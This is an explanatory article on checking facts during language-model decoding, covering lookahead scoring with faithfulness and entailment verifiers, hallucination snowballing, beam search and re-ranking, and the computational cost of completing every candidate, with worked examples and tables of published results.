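# Checking Facts While a Language Model Writes: Lookahead Decoding, Its Computational Cost and Cheaper Verifiers

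## How a language model chooses its words and where a fact can be checked

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a large amount of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its sentences are fluent even when they are false. Researchers call a generated statement a *hallucination* if the source or the facts do not support it. Some methods try to prevent hallucinations during writing by using a second program, the *verifier*, to score how well the text is supported. The score then changes which words the writing model, the *generator*, chooses next. *Lookahead* methods first generate a temporary continuation so that the verifier has a complete text to score. This can make generation tens of times slower, and researchers have since put considerable work into getting the same benefit with less computation. Most experiments test summarisation and question answering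 on open models with about 1 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results may not carry over to much larger commercial systems.

### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. To turn logits into probabilities, the program raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

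Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, give an example in which a summary begins "Former goalkeeper". The man in the source document is called Nicky, but the generator's likeliest next token is "Jeremy". Suppose that the vocabulary held only four names, with these invented logits:

| Candidate | Logit | Probability | Probability after top-p sampling's cut (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
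| Jeremy | 2.0 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Nicky | 1.6 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Roy | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| David | −0.5 | 0.04 | 0 |

*Greedy decoding* takes the most likely token, so it writes "Jeremy". *Top-p sampling*, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and uses them to draw a token at random. Here it drops "David" and writes "Nicky" about one time in three.

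*Beam search* keeps several partial texts at once and extends the ones with the highest total probability, which is the product of the probabilities of their tokens. With two beams, the search keeps both "Former goalkeeper Jeremy" and "Former goalkeeper Nicky" after the first step. Suppose the document contains Nicky's surname, which then gets a probability of 0.9, but no surname for Jeremy, so the most likely guess gets 0.3. The totals are now 0.33 × 0.9 = 0.30 for Nicky and 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.15 for Jeremy. Beam search therefore ranks the right name first, although it has not checked any facts.

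That kind of luck is not dependable. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, compared the three strategies using BART-large, a summariser of 406 million parameters, and asked people to rate 200 summaries from each of two news datasets. On CNN/DM, raters found no factual error in 92.5% of greedy summaries, 81.5% of sampled ones and 98% of those from a ten-wide beam search. On the harder XSum dataset the figures were 45%, 32% and 43.5%. Randomness hurt on both, and beam search helped on only one. (Sampling remains common for open-ended writing because, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, observed, beam search there tends to produce bland or looping text.)

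Wan and colleagues also looked at the summaries that beam search had found but not returned. As the beam grew wider, the most faithful summary in it improved clearly, while the most probable one improved only a little. Beam search had therefore often found a more faithful summary than the one it returned, but probability was a poor way to identify it.

### Agreement with a source, agreement with the world

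*Faithfulness* means that a generated text agrees with a source document supplied to the model. *Factuality* means that the text agrees with the world, whether or not a source was supplied. A text can have one without the other. If a newspaper misprints the goalkeeper's age, a summary that copies the misprint is faithful but false. If the summary correctly adds a club that the article never mentions, the addition is factual but unfaithful.

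Papers use the related terms *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucination less consistently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), intrinsic hallucinations contradict the user's prompt and extrinsic ones contradict the training data or external reality. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) instead describe extrinsic hallucinations as claims that cannot be verified.

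A verifier that checks text against a document works only when a document is available, as in summarisation or question answering over retrieved passages. For a biography written from the model's memory, someone must first retrieve evidence. Other methods use the generator's own uncertainty or its internal activations, so they need no document while the model writes. These signals can indicate a possible error, but they are weaker than a comparison with evidence.

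### Entailment models and half-finished sentences

The usual verifier for faithfulness is an *entailment model*, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model. It takes two texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and returns the probability that the hypothesis follows from the premise, whether or not the premise is true. For a summary, the premise is the source document and the hypothesis is what the generator wrote. Given the premise "Nicky, who kept goal for the club for ten years, opened a school on Monday," a good entailment model gives "Former goalkeeper Nicky opened a school" a probability near one and the same sentence with "Jeremy" in place of "Nicky" a probability near zero. Harary and colleagues treat a hypothesis as entailed if its probability is above 0.5.

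To check facts while the model writes, the verifier would have to judge a *prefix*, the unfinished text so far. A prefix such as "Former goalkeeper Nicky opened" does not yet assert anything, so it is unclear what it would mean for it to follow from the article. Entailment models are also trained on complete sentences rather than fragments.

Harary and colleagues measured how much this matters by scoring verifiers on F1, a scale from 0 to 100 that combines the share of real errors a verifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On prefixes covering roughly the first third of a sentence, a one-billion-parameter entailment model trained on complete texts scored 4.9. Further training on unfinished text raised the score to 27.0, which is still low. Wan and colleagues had the same problem with other faithfulness metrics, so their lookahead method writes out the whole summary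 before scoring it.

### Reading in parallel, writing in sequence

A model can read many tokens at once but must write them one at a time, and the computing time of all these methods depends on this difference.

Each attention layer of a language model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, converts the matches into weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. A mask stops any token from drawing on later ones, as Fu, Bailis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Break the Sequential Dependency of LLM Inference Using Lookahead Decoding*. The keys and values for "Former goalkeeper" are therefore the same whichever name comes next. The program can store them in a *key-value cache* and process only the new token at the next step.

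Suppose the prompt is 500 tokens long and the summary 50. All 500 prompt tokens are known in advance, so the model processes them in one parallel pass, which also yields the probabilities for the first token of the summary. The other 49 tokens take 49 more passes, each of which has to wait for the one before. With the cache, the model processes 549 tokens in all. Without it, every pass would reprocess the prompt and the summary so far, for a total of 26,225 tokens.

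Even with a cache, generating tokens one at a time is slow for the amount of arithmetic involved. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, and the processor must read nearly all of that from memory to generate a single token, but does little arithmetic with it. Fu and colleagues therefore estimate that checking several tokens in parallel takes about as long as generating one. For the same reason, *latency*, the elapsed time, can be far out of proportion to the number of arithmetic operations.

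A verifier reads a finished sentence in one pass, whereas a method that must first write a continuation needs one sequential step for each token of that continuation. Branching itself takes little computation, because "Nicky" and "Jeremy" can share the cache for everything before them. A *rollback* deletes recent tokens and generates them again, and the program discards only the deleted tokens' cache entries. A verifier can keep its own cache if it also reads strictly from left to right. If its representations of earlier tokens depend on later ones, it must reread the text after each new word.

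### The other "lookahead decoding"

Fu and colleagues exploit the same asymmetry in a technique they named *lookahead decoding*, which does not check facts. It guesses several short runs of tokens in parallel and keeps those that the model would have produced anyway. This sped up generation by up to 1.8 times on a chat benchmark and up to 4 times on code completion with several processors. The output distribution does not change, so a model that would have written "Jeremy" still writes "Jeremy", but sooner. Fact-checking lookahead, by contrast, changes the output and slows generation down.

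### Three moments for a check

A check can come before the generator picks a token. After "Former goalkeeper", for example, the verifier scores "Jeremy", "Nicky" and "Roy", and the decoder lowers the logits of the names with poor support. If the verifier is right, this can keep a false name out of the text. But it has to score several candidates at every step, based on either an unfinished sentence or a prediction of how it will end.

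Another option is to check at punctuation, such as a comma or a full stop. The verifier then has a whole clause to judge and runs far less often. But the false name has already been written by then, and removing it means discarding the tokens written since.

The system can also check facts after the text is finished. Wan and colleagues used beam search to generate ten complete summaries and picked the one with the best combined score on several automatic faithfulness metrics. On XSum, the share of summaries without a factual error rose from 43.5% to 49.5%. This method can only help if at least one of the ten summaries is correct, and all ten may contain the same wrong name.

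Without a source document, a late check also has to find its own evidence. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, built a checker that splits a response into single facts, compares each with a Wikipedia page and, if that fails, runs a Google search. It agreed with human annotators on 89% of facts from generated biographies. Checking a response took about seven minutes and cost about seven cents, which is reasonable for an evaluation but far too slow and expensive to repeat between tokens.

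### How one error draws others after it

The case for checking early is stronger if one error leads to others. Every token stays in the prefix, and all later probabilities depend on it. A model trained to produce plausible continuations will therefore tend to follow a mistake with text that is consistent with it.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections to ChatGPT and GPT-4. In over 95% of cases the first token was "Yes" or "No", before any working-out, and a justification followed even when the answer was wrong. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, but when asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. Across the three sets of questions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims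 as false in a fresh session, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues thought that beam search might help because it keeps several possible openings as the text is generated, but OpenAI's interface did not offer it.

In later experiments, researchers inserted the errors themselves. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and falsified a chosen share of the earlier answers. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of false answers rose, even for models with over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer did not show the effect. Amit and colleagues used a task in which each DNA letter maps to its partner by a fixed rule, so no answer depends on an earlier one. Corrupting the earlier output still made the next item less accurate, and it lowered accuracy more than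 correcting errors raised it.

The evidence for ordinary prose is mixed. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that in long answers by Qwen3 models, a false claim was 1.08 times as likely after a false claim as after a true one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. The models' uncertainty rose at the first fabrication and then halved within a token, so the text that followed looked confident. But false claims also cluster where a topic is hard. Chakrabarti limited the comparison to answers with both true and false claims, which only partly corrects for this.

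Zhao and colleagues tested whether an early error leads to later ones and found almost no effect. They falsified the first sentence of biographies written by GPT-4o, for instance by changing a birth date, and had the model continue. The share of correct facts fell from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, but rose from 90.8% to 91.2% across all the text after the first sentence. They concluded that long biographies became less accurate mainly because the model ran out of facts it could reliably recall.

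These results probably conflict less than they seem to. After writing "No, 9677 is not prime", a model is expected to give a factorisation, which will be false because 9677 is prime. A wrong birth date, by contrast, has little effect on the rest of a biography. "Jeremy" falls in between, because the surname after it will also be wrong, but the next sentence can go back to the document. None of these experiments measured snowballing in summaries of a supplied document, where much of the work on checking during generation has been done. For such summaries, the case for catching a wrong name early therefore rests more on the error itself than on evidence that it leads to others.

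A false statement may also become harder to recognise as more text surrounds it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied chains of language models in which each model rewrites the previous one's output, turning raw figures into narrative and then into approved conclusions. Running the same checks between stages, instead of once at the end, cut the share of hallucinations that survived by 42.2 percentage points. A check after the first stage alone caught 75.4% of the hallucinations, when they were still bare numbers that a program could compare with reference values. Each stage produces a whole document, so the result is only an analogy for token-by-token decoding.

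## Scoring a candidate by writing out its future

Lookahead scoring evaluates a fragment such as "Former goalkeeper Jeremy" by completing it first. For each candidate token, the generator writes a temporary continuation and the verifier scores the resulting text. The decoder combines that score with the candidate's probability, adds the best candidate to the summary and discards the continuations. It repeats this process for every token.

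### Adding an estimate of the future

*NEUROLOGIC A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) ranks partial texts much as A-star search, a route-finding algorithm from 1968, ranks unfinished routes. A-star adds the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance remaining. Similarly, a candidate text's score is s + h, where s is the log probability of the text so far and h is an estimate of how well the rest will turn out. To estimate h, the generator writes one or more short continuations and the method uses the best one, because there are far too many possible endings to try them all. If h is always zero, the method is ordinary beam search.

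Lu and colleagues used this to make a generator include required words. In one of their examples, the sentence still has to mention "snow", and the most likely next word is "summer". "Winter" is less likely but makes "snow" more probable later in the sentence, so the decoder chooses "winter". The estimate h depends on the required word's highest probability at any position in the continuation. The generator computes that probability anyway, so this kind of lookahead needs no separate verifier.

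The gains were largest on hard tasks. When GPT-2, an early language model, wrote questions from given keywords without training for the task, lookahead raised the share of keywords it used from 90.6% to 100%. Lu and colleagues also compared several ways of writing the continuation, including greedy decoding, beam search and random sampling. The results were similar, and greedy decoding was the fastest. On the task where they varied the continuation's length, about five to seven tokens worked best. Longer continuations did worse, probably because the generator's predictions of its own text become less reliable further ahead.

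### From required words to faithfulness

Wan and colleagues kept the sum but replaced the word requirement with a faithfulness score. Their rule for a candidate token y_t is:

f(y_t) = log P(y_1…y_t | x) + w · max h(y_1…y_(t+l), x)

In this formula, x is the source document and y_1…y_t is the prefix ending in the candidate. The function h scores the faithfulness of that prefix together with a continuation of l tokens, and the maximum is taken over all the continuations generated for that candidate. The weight w sets how much faithfulness counts relative to probability. In the main experiments, the generator continues only the five most likely tokens at each step. Each gets a single greedy continuation, so the maximum has no effect.

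Wan and colleagues used BS-Fact for h, which is a similarity measure rather than an entailment model. It represents each token as a list of numbers that reflects its context, finds the most similar source token for each summary token, and averages the similarities. It is quick to compute and agrees fairly well with human judgement, but its values lie close together. On XSum the average was 0.894 for plain beam search and 0.908 with lookahead, so the weight has to be large. They tried values from 5 to 55 and settled on 25 for CNN/DM and 55 for XSum. Since 55 was the highest value they tried, a larger weight might have suited XSum better.

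In their illustration, the generator gives "World" a higher probability than "British" as the next word. The summary that follows from "World" is unfaithful, however, while the one that follows from "British" is faithful. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Candidate | Probability | Log probability | Score of completed summary | Total with w = 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.88 | 47.71 |
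| British | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.90 | 48.30 |

The decoder writes "British". The log probability of the earlier words is the same for both candidates, so the table omits it. At this weight, an advantage of 0.01 in the faithfulness score offsets a probability 1.7 times lower. With a weight of 25, "World" would have won narrowly, 21.31 to 21.30.

### Why the continuation runs to the end

A continuation of six tokens is long enough to show whether "snow" is coming, but faithfulness metrics need the whole summary.

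Wan and colleagues tested greedy decoding with BS-Fact applied directly to the prefix, without any continuation. They judged the results with DAE, a separate metric that flags a sentence if any grammatical relation in it is unsupported by the source. On XSum, DAE flagged 65.4% of summaries from plain greedy decoding, 64.1% when BS-Fact scored the bare prefix and 60.5% when it scored the completed summary. On CNN/DM the figures were 8.2%, 8.2% and 5.7%. The continuation accounted for most of the benefit on XSum and all of it on CNN/DM. The comparison covers only the two extremes, so it does not show whether finishing the current sentence would be enough in a summary of several sentences.

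### An entailment model inside beam search

Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, combined lookahead with an entailment model. For a beam of B partial summaries, each step of their algorithm runs as follows:

1. For each partial summary, the generator proposes its 2B likeliest next tokens. They used a beam of five, which makes up to 50 candidates per step.
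2. If the partial summary is still below a minimum length, the decoder ranks its candidates by probability alone. A summary of a few words may not yet contain the names that a verifier could check, and completions from such a short start tend to converge on the same text.
3. Otherwise the generator completes each candidate greedily, up to 60 tokens, paying most attention to the parts of the article that relate to the partial summary.
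4. The entailment model checks the completed summary against the article and returns a probability, P_entail.
5. The decoder computes (1 − α) · P + α · P_entail, where P is the generator's probability for the candidate. It adds the result to the partial summary's running total and keeps the B highest totals. It sets finished summaries aside until it has B of them.

Sridhar and Visser added the extra guidance in step 3 because they noticed that plain greedy completions used similar words whatever the candidate was, which makes it hard for the verifier to tell candidates apart. They measure how close each word of the article is in meaning to the words of the partial summary. One version hides the distant words from the generator, which encourages copying. A softer version only gives those words less weight, and they recommend it for summaries that paraphrase heavily.

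The paper's pseudocode and equation use α differently. The pseudocode multiplies the generator's probability by α, while the equation, used in step 5 above, multiplies the entailment score by it. The equation is consistent with the rest of the paper, which recommends a higher α where faithfulness matters more. It also fits a published example, in which the model summarizes an article about a tennis player's car accident that killed another person. When α is zero, all five summaries in the beam wrongly report that the player died, but none do when α is 0.2 or 0.8, the value used in the main experiments.

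Sridhar and Visser add the entailment score to a running total, so a low score at one step counts against a partial summary until the end. Wan and colleagues instead replace the previous estimate with each new one. A mistaken estimate can still push a good candidate out of the beam, but if the candidate stays in, the mistake doesn't affect its later scores.

Newer methods use the same idea outside summarisation. *Self-Correcting RAG* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) answers questions from retrieved documents using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of partial answers and uses the scores of completed ones to decide which branches to extend. The system uses an entailment model to compare each sentence of an answer with the best-matching piece of evidence, and heavily penalises contradictions in the answer's score. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, it answered 22.7% of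 questions exactly right on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents, compared with 18.2% for the best earlier system in the comparison. Xu and colleagues also changed how the system selects its documents, so the gain does not come from the search alone.

*DeepLook* (2026) uses the generator's own confidence instead of a verifier. In long chains of reasoning, it writes several alternative next passages, temporarily extends each one, and keeps the passage whose extension has the highest average confidence. This can steer the generator away from confused reasoning, but it doesn't protect against false statements that the generator produces with high confidence.

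### Steering the search or choosing at the end

Re-ranking, which picks the best of several finished summaries, uses the same verifiers with much less computation, but the right word may not appear in any of those summaries. If every partial summary containing "British" drops out of the beam at the third word, re-ranking cannot restore the word. Lookahead applies the verifier's score at the third word, while "British" is still available.

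In *Incremental Beam Manipulation for Natural Language Generation*, Hargreaves, Vlachos and Emerson (2021) studied a generator that turned database records about restaurants into sentences. They recorded when the beam could no longer produce any of the human-written reference texts. With a beam of three, the final beam contained a reference in only 60 of 547 cases. In over half of the cases, every reference had dropped out within the first six steps. This is a strict test, since a sentence can be correct without matching a reference word for word, but it shows that much of the choice has already been made when re-ranking starts.

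Their remedy was an early form of lookahead. At chosen steps, the generator completed each partial text greedily, and a small trained network moved the quarter with the worst completions to the bottom of the ranking. On the restaurant data, this beat re-ranking the final beam by 1.04 points of BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the references. On a second dataset, the two methods performed about equally. Hargreaves and colleagues also got better results by intervening at some steps than at all of them. The completions and the ranking network both introduce errors, which can accumulate. The researchers advise against intervening very early, when there is little text to judge and the beam can still hold most of the good options.

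Wan and colleagues also combined the two approaches, using lookahead to fill the beam and then re-ranking the finished summaries. On XSum, DAE flagged 63.5% of summaries from plain beam search, 51.5% with re-ranking alone, 50.0% with lookahead alone and 41.0% with both. They did not have people rate the combination.

### What human raters and automatic metrics found

The best evidence for lookahead comes from the human ratings that Wan and colleagues collected, which also covered this method. Three people judged each summary, and the majority verdict counted:

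| Method | XSum, no factual error | XSum, major error | CNN/DM, no factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 43.5% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Beam search, then re-ranking | 49.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5% | 31.5% | 98.5% |

In the paper's text, lookahead leads re-ranking by 5 points on XSum, but the lead calculated from the ratings is 7. On CNN/DM, plain beam search left almost no room for improvement, so only the XSum results are useful for comparing the methods. With 200 summaries per method, a gap of up to about 10 points could easily be chance if the samples were independent. Lookahead's 13-point lead over beam search is larger than that, but its 7-point lead over re-ranking is not. Because all the methods summarised the same articles, a paired analysis could detect smaller differences. The raters agreed only moderately on XSum, scoring 0.57 on a scale where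 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A summary can avoid errors by saying very little or by copying the source. Other raters picked the most and least informative of five summaries of each article. They judged lookahead's summaries clearly more informative on both datasets, although agreement among these raters was low. Lookahead's summaries also copied somewhat more. On the rated XSum examples, a measure of rewording fell by 7% relative to plain beam search, while the share of faithful summaries rose by 30%.

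Automatic metrics are harder to interpret here, because each method selects for some of them. BS-Fact naturally rises when the decoder uses it to choose every token. Similarly, the re-ranker chose its summaries partly by their scores on FactCC, a trained classifier of factual errors. On XSum, the FactCC scores were 23.0 for beam search, 23.4 with lookahead and 40.1 with re-ranking, but human raters rated lookahead above re-ranking.

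Sridhar and Visser report weaker results. Four annotators rated the faithfulness of summaries of 50 articles, half from XSum and half from CNN/DM, on a scale from 1 to 5. Lookahead averaged 3.48 and plain beam search 3.37. They report a statistically significant advantage for lookahead over two other methods for reducing hallucinations, but not over plain beam search. Their four automatic metrics gave mixed results on XSum, and on CNN/DM the lookahead summaries scored below those from beam search on all four. They suspect that this is partly because beam search copies more from the article, which tends to raise scores on these metrics.

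Lookahead can only pick the most faithful of the candidates that the generator produces, and even that one may contain errors. In one published example, the article reports that Atletico Madrid lost to a late goal by Charles, a striker for Malaga. The summary from plain beam search credited the only goal to Cristiano Ronaldo, who does not appear in the article. With lookahead, the summary said that Atletico "lost 1-0 to Charles at the Nou Camp", which gets the defeat right but names the striker as the opposing team and invents the stadium.

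Two other groups tested the method of Wan and colleagues on newer generators. In *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023) applied it to Flan-T5 XL, a general-purpose model with about 3 billion parameters. They scored the summaries with AlignScore, a learned faithfulness metric that the method did not use to choose tokens. Switching from greedy decoding to the method raised the score from 0.723 to 0.767 on XSum, from 0.840 to 0.874 on CNN/DM and from 0.765 to 0.816 on a third news dataset.

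Harary and colleagues used a Llama model with one billion parameters and replaced BS-Fact with an entailment model. They tested 2,500 articles from each of two datasets. The share of summary sentences that a larger entailment model classified as supported rose from 66.7% to 70.9% on XSum and from 71.7% to 75.9% on CNN/DM. Overlap with the reference summaries fell slightly on both. The benefit therefore does not depend on one generator or one verifier, although all of these generators are small by current standards and all the texts are news summaries.

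### When the error lies only in the continuation

A lookahead score applies to the whole completed text, including words that the decoder will never keep. Suppose that, for the article about Nicky, who opened a school on Monday, the continuation from "Former goalkeeper Nicky" is "opened a school on Tuesday", and the one from "Former goalkeeper Jeremy" is "opened a school on Monday". Each sentence contains one error, so an entailment model gives both a probability near zero. The choice then depends on the generator's own probabilities, which favor "Jeremy", so the decoder writes that name. But "Nicky" was correct, and the decoder could still have avoided "Tuesday" when it reached that word.

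Harary and colleagues object that lookahead judges a prefix by a single continuation. They call a prefix entailed if some sensible completion of it would follow from the source. A faithful continuation therefore shows that the prefix is entailed, but an unfaithful one is inconclusive because a different completion might be faithful. They suspect that this noise is why lookahead improved faithfulness less than their own method, which scores the prefix directly, but they did not test that explanation separately.

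The harm depends partly on the verifier. If every continuation contains the same later mistake, an averaged similarity score such as BS-Fact falls by roughly the same amount for all candidates, so their order hardly changes. But an entailment model may score them all near zero, hiding the difference between a right name and a wrong one. Sridhar and Visser set a minimum length that removes the earliest and least certain guesses, but their running total keeps any unfair penalty from later steps.

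Writing several continuations and keeping the best score should also help, since a sound prefix is then more likely to get at least one good ending, but the evidence is mixed. When Wan and colleagues used beam search to write the continuations, one metric rose considerably on CNN/DM, but results on XSum did not improve. They suspect that the wider search finds good endings that the actual decoder never reaches because it considers fewer options.

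It is sometimes right to penalize a true prefix. Liu and colleagues give the example of a text whose author describes sharing a home with a dog but never says where the home is. A summary that begins "I live in" is not yet false, but the generator is now likely to name a place, and greedy decoding produces "I live in New York." Beginning with "I live with" leads to "my dog", which the text supports. "I live in" would pass under the definition of Harary and colleagues, because "I live in a home with my dog" is a sensible and faithful ending. Lookahead would give it a low score, because this generator is unlikely to write that ending. The likely ending is what matters when choosing the next word, but it can be misleading when finding out where a text went wrong.

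Research on mathematical reasoning supports this distinction. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers to judge the individual steps of a solution. They labelled some of the training data by completing the solution from each step and checking whether the completions reached the right answer. They argue that such labels measure a step's future potential rather than its correctness. The resulting verifier was worse at finding the first wrong step than one trained on a smaller set of human labels, with F1 scores of 40.1 and 56.5 respectively. But the two did about equally well at picking the best of eight finished solutions, with 65.9% and 64.9% correct. A simple majority vote reached 66.2%, so neither verifier improved on it. Labels that blame the wrong step seem to do less harm when a verifier chooses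 between candidates, as in decoding, than when it has to locate an error.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined both ways in which completions can mislead, using 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first error. The error was placed too early when the completing model failed after a correct step, and too late when the model repaired a wrong step and still reached the right answer. A later sentence in a summary cannot erase a wrong name in this way, because a faithfulness verifier reads the whole summary, although a score averaged over many words can make the error look small. Errors were placed too early mostly on questions that the completing model could rarely solve by itself. If the same is true of summaries, sound candidates will be underscored most on the articles that the generator summarises badly, where checking is needed most.

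## Why completing every candidate is expensive

A lookahead decoder generates far more text than it returns. The amount it generates depends on the length of the finished text (T), the number of partial texts in the beam (B), the number of candidate tokens tested for each partial text (M), and the length of the continuations.

### Counting the temporary tokens

Suppose every continuation runs to the end of the summary. At the first step, a candidate takes up one of the T places and its continuation fills the other T − 1. At the next step a continuation has T − 2 tokens, and the last token of the summary needs none. These lengths add up to T(T − 1)/2. Each of the B partial summaries has M candidates, and each candidate gets its own continuation, so the decoder writes about

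B × M × T(T − 1)/2

temporary tokens. A summary twice as long therefore requires about four times as many. Lu and colleagues stop each continuation after a fixed window of d tokens, which gives B × M × T × d. That total only doubles when the length doubles.

In their experiments with a one-billion-parameter generator, Harary and colleagues used three beams and tested about six candidates per beam on average. With these values and a summary of 50 tokens, the counts are:

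| | Plain beam search | Window of six tokens | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the beams themselves | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Temporary tokens | 0 | 5,400 | 22,050 |
| Verifier calls | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Sequential generator steps, at best | 50 | 350 | 1,275 |

Full completion generates 147 temporary tokens for every token that plain beam search generates. The figures for the window are slightly too high because the last few windows reach the end of the summary before they are full.

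The published methods test more candidates than this. Sridhar and Visser's method tests 50 per step, and may generate 3,000 temporary tokens to extend five partial summaries by one token. Wan and colleagues' method also tests 50 candidates per step with its usual beam of ten.

Longer texts require far more temporary tokens. With the settings in the table, a 500-token answer would require over 2.2 million. If the answer consisted of ten 50-token sentences, completing only the current sentence would reduce the count to 220,500.

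### What parallel processing can hide

The temporary tokens, the verifier calls and the waiting are separate costs, and running work in parallel helps with each to a different degree.

Each temporary token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter of the generator, by the approximation that Harary and colleagues use. But the 18 continuations in the example do not depend on one another, so the processor can add a token to each of them in a single pass, which may take little longer than a pass for one token. This technique is called *batching*. In Wan and colleagues' timings, beam search with ten partial texts took about four hours and greedy decoding about two, although beam search processed ten times as many tokens.

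Batching keeps this extra computation from slowing generation only while the processor has spare capacity. A busy server already fills its passes with tokens for many users, so each temporary token takes the place of one that another user is waiting for.

The verifier can also score all 18 completed summaries of a step in one batch, but its input includes the article as well as the summary. If the article is 500 tokens long, a verifier that reprocesses both at every call processes 900 × 550 = 495,000 tokens, over 20 times as many as the generator produces. It processes them in parallel, but the amount of computation is still considerable. A verifier that caches the article and the shared prefix processes only about 23,000 new tokens.

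The verifier's size also affects how much computation is needed. In *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2024) leave out verifier time because they found it negligible compared with the time taken by their generators, which have 7 to 13 billion parameters. One of their two verifiers only counts how many required words appear in the text. Sridhar and Visser use a verifier that is larger than the generator. Their entailment model is based on BART-large and the generator is BART-base, so the 50 entailment calls per step are a substantial part of the computation.

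Batching cannot remove the waiting, because the generator must still write each continuation one token at a time. At the first step of the example, it needs one pass to find the candidates and 49 more to complete them. The second step takes 49 passes, the third takes 48, and so on, for a total of 1,275. Even with unlimited hardware, full completion needs (T + 1)/2 times as many sequential passes as ordinary decoding, or 25.5 times as many for 50 tokens. If each pass took ten milliseconds, a summary that normally takes half a second would take almost 13 seconds. For 500 tokens, the time would rise from five seconds to about 21 minutes.

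Sridhar and Visser acknowledge the delay and suggest offsetting it by processing the beams in parallel and checking less often. Parallel processing can bring the time down towards this minimum, but going below it requires shorter continuations or checking at fewer steps. For example, *AdaDec* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks ahead at only about 6.75% of steps when generating computer code.

### Why the decoder discards nearly everything

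At each step of the example, the decoder completes 18 candidates and keeps at most three. For each one it keeps, it retains only the candidate token and discards the continuation.

The decoder then generates some of the discarded text again. Suppose the greedy continuation from "Former goalkeeper Nicky" is "opened a school on Monday". At the next step, "opened" is the likeliest candidate, and its greedy continuation is "a school on Monday". Greedy decoding always gives the same result from the same prefix, so the decoder has already written this summary and the verifier has already scored it. By storing the summary and its score, the decoder could skip one candidate per beam at every step after the first. In the example, this would save 3,528 of the 22,050 temporary tokens, or about a sixth. The decoder would still have to complete the other candidates, such as "launched" or "has", because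 it has not yet generated their continuations.

This saving would not be exact for Sridhar and Visser's guided continuations, because adding "opened" to the partial summary may also change the guidance.

Wan and colleagues recognise the waste and propose using stored continuations differently, by having the decoder return one directly if it is already a good summary. This could save more computation because the search would end early, but they leave the idea for future work.

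Many of the comparisons are also between words that don't affect factual accuracy. Whether "a" or "the" follows "opened" will rarely make a summary false, but a decoder that checks every step completes the summary for both words.

### Measured running times

The measured slowdowns vary widely. Wan and colleagues report 3.00 seconds per summary with lookahead and 0.39 seconds with greedy decoding. Harary and colleagues, using a Llama generator, measured nearly two minutes per summary on XSum and over two and a half minutes on CNN/DM. Nakshatri and colleagues used a fixed window and describe lookahead as 8.62 to 15.35 times as expensive as greedy decoding. Their figures are numbers of generator calls per token, not times:

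| Study and task | Generator's parameters | Length of continuation | Ordinary decoding | With lookahead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, XSum | 406 million | to the end | 0.39 s | 3.00 s | 7.7 |
| Harary and colleagues, XSum | 1 billion | to the end | 1.74 s | 114.1 s | 66 |
| Harary and colleagues, CNN/DM | 1 billion | to the end | 1.93 s | 158.9 s | 82 |
| Nakshatri and colleagues, required words | 7–13 billion | 3 tokens | 1 call | 8.6–9.0 calls | 8.6–9.0 |
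| Nakshatri and colleagues, harmless replies | 7–13 billion | 5 tokens | 1 call | 14.0–15.4 calls | 14.0–15.4 |

The call counts are close to what the formula predicts. Nakshatri and colleagues keep a single partial text and test three candidates at each step, so a window of three tokens requires 3 × 3 = 9 temporary tokens for each token of output, and a window of five requires 15. These counts do not measure speed. If the three continuations ran in parallel, each output token would need only four sequential passes with the shorter window, or six with the longer one.

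Their operation count also makes beam search look slower than it may be in practice. By that count, a beam of three takes 2.9 times as much computation as greedy decoding and a beam of five takes 4.9 times as much, but the ten-wide beam of Wan and colleagues took only about twice as long as greedy decoding. The number of operations matters for energy use and for a server's total capacity, but elapsed time also depends on how much of the work can run in parallel.

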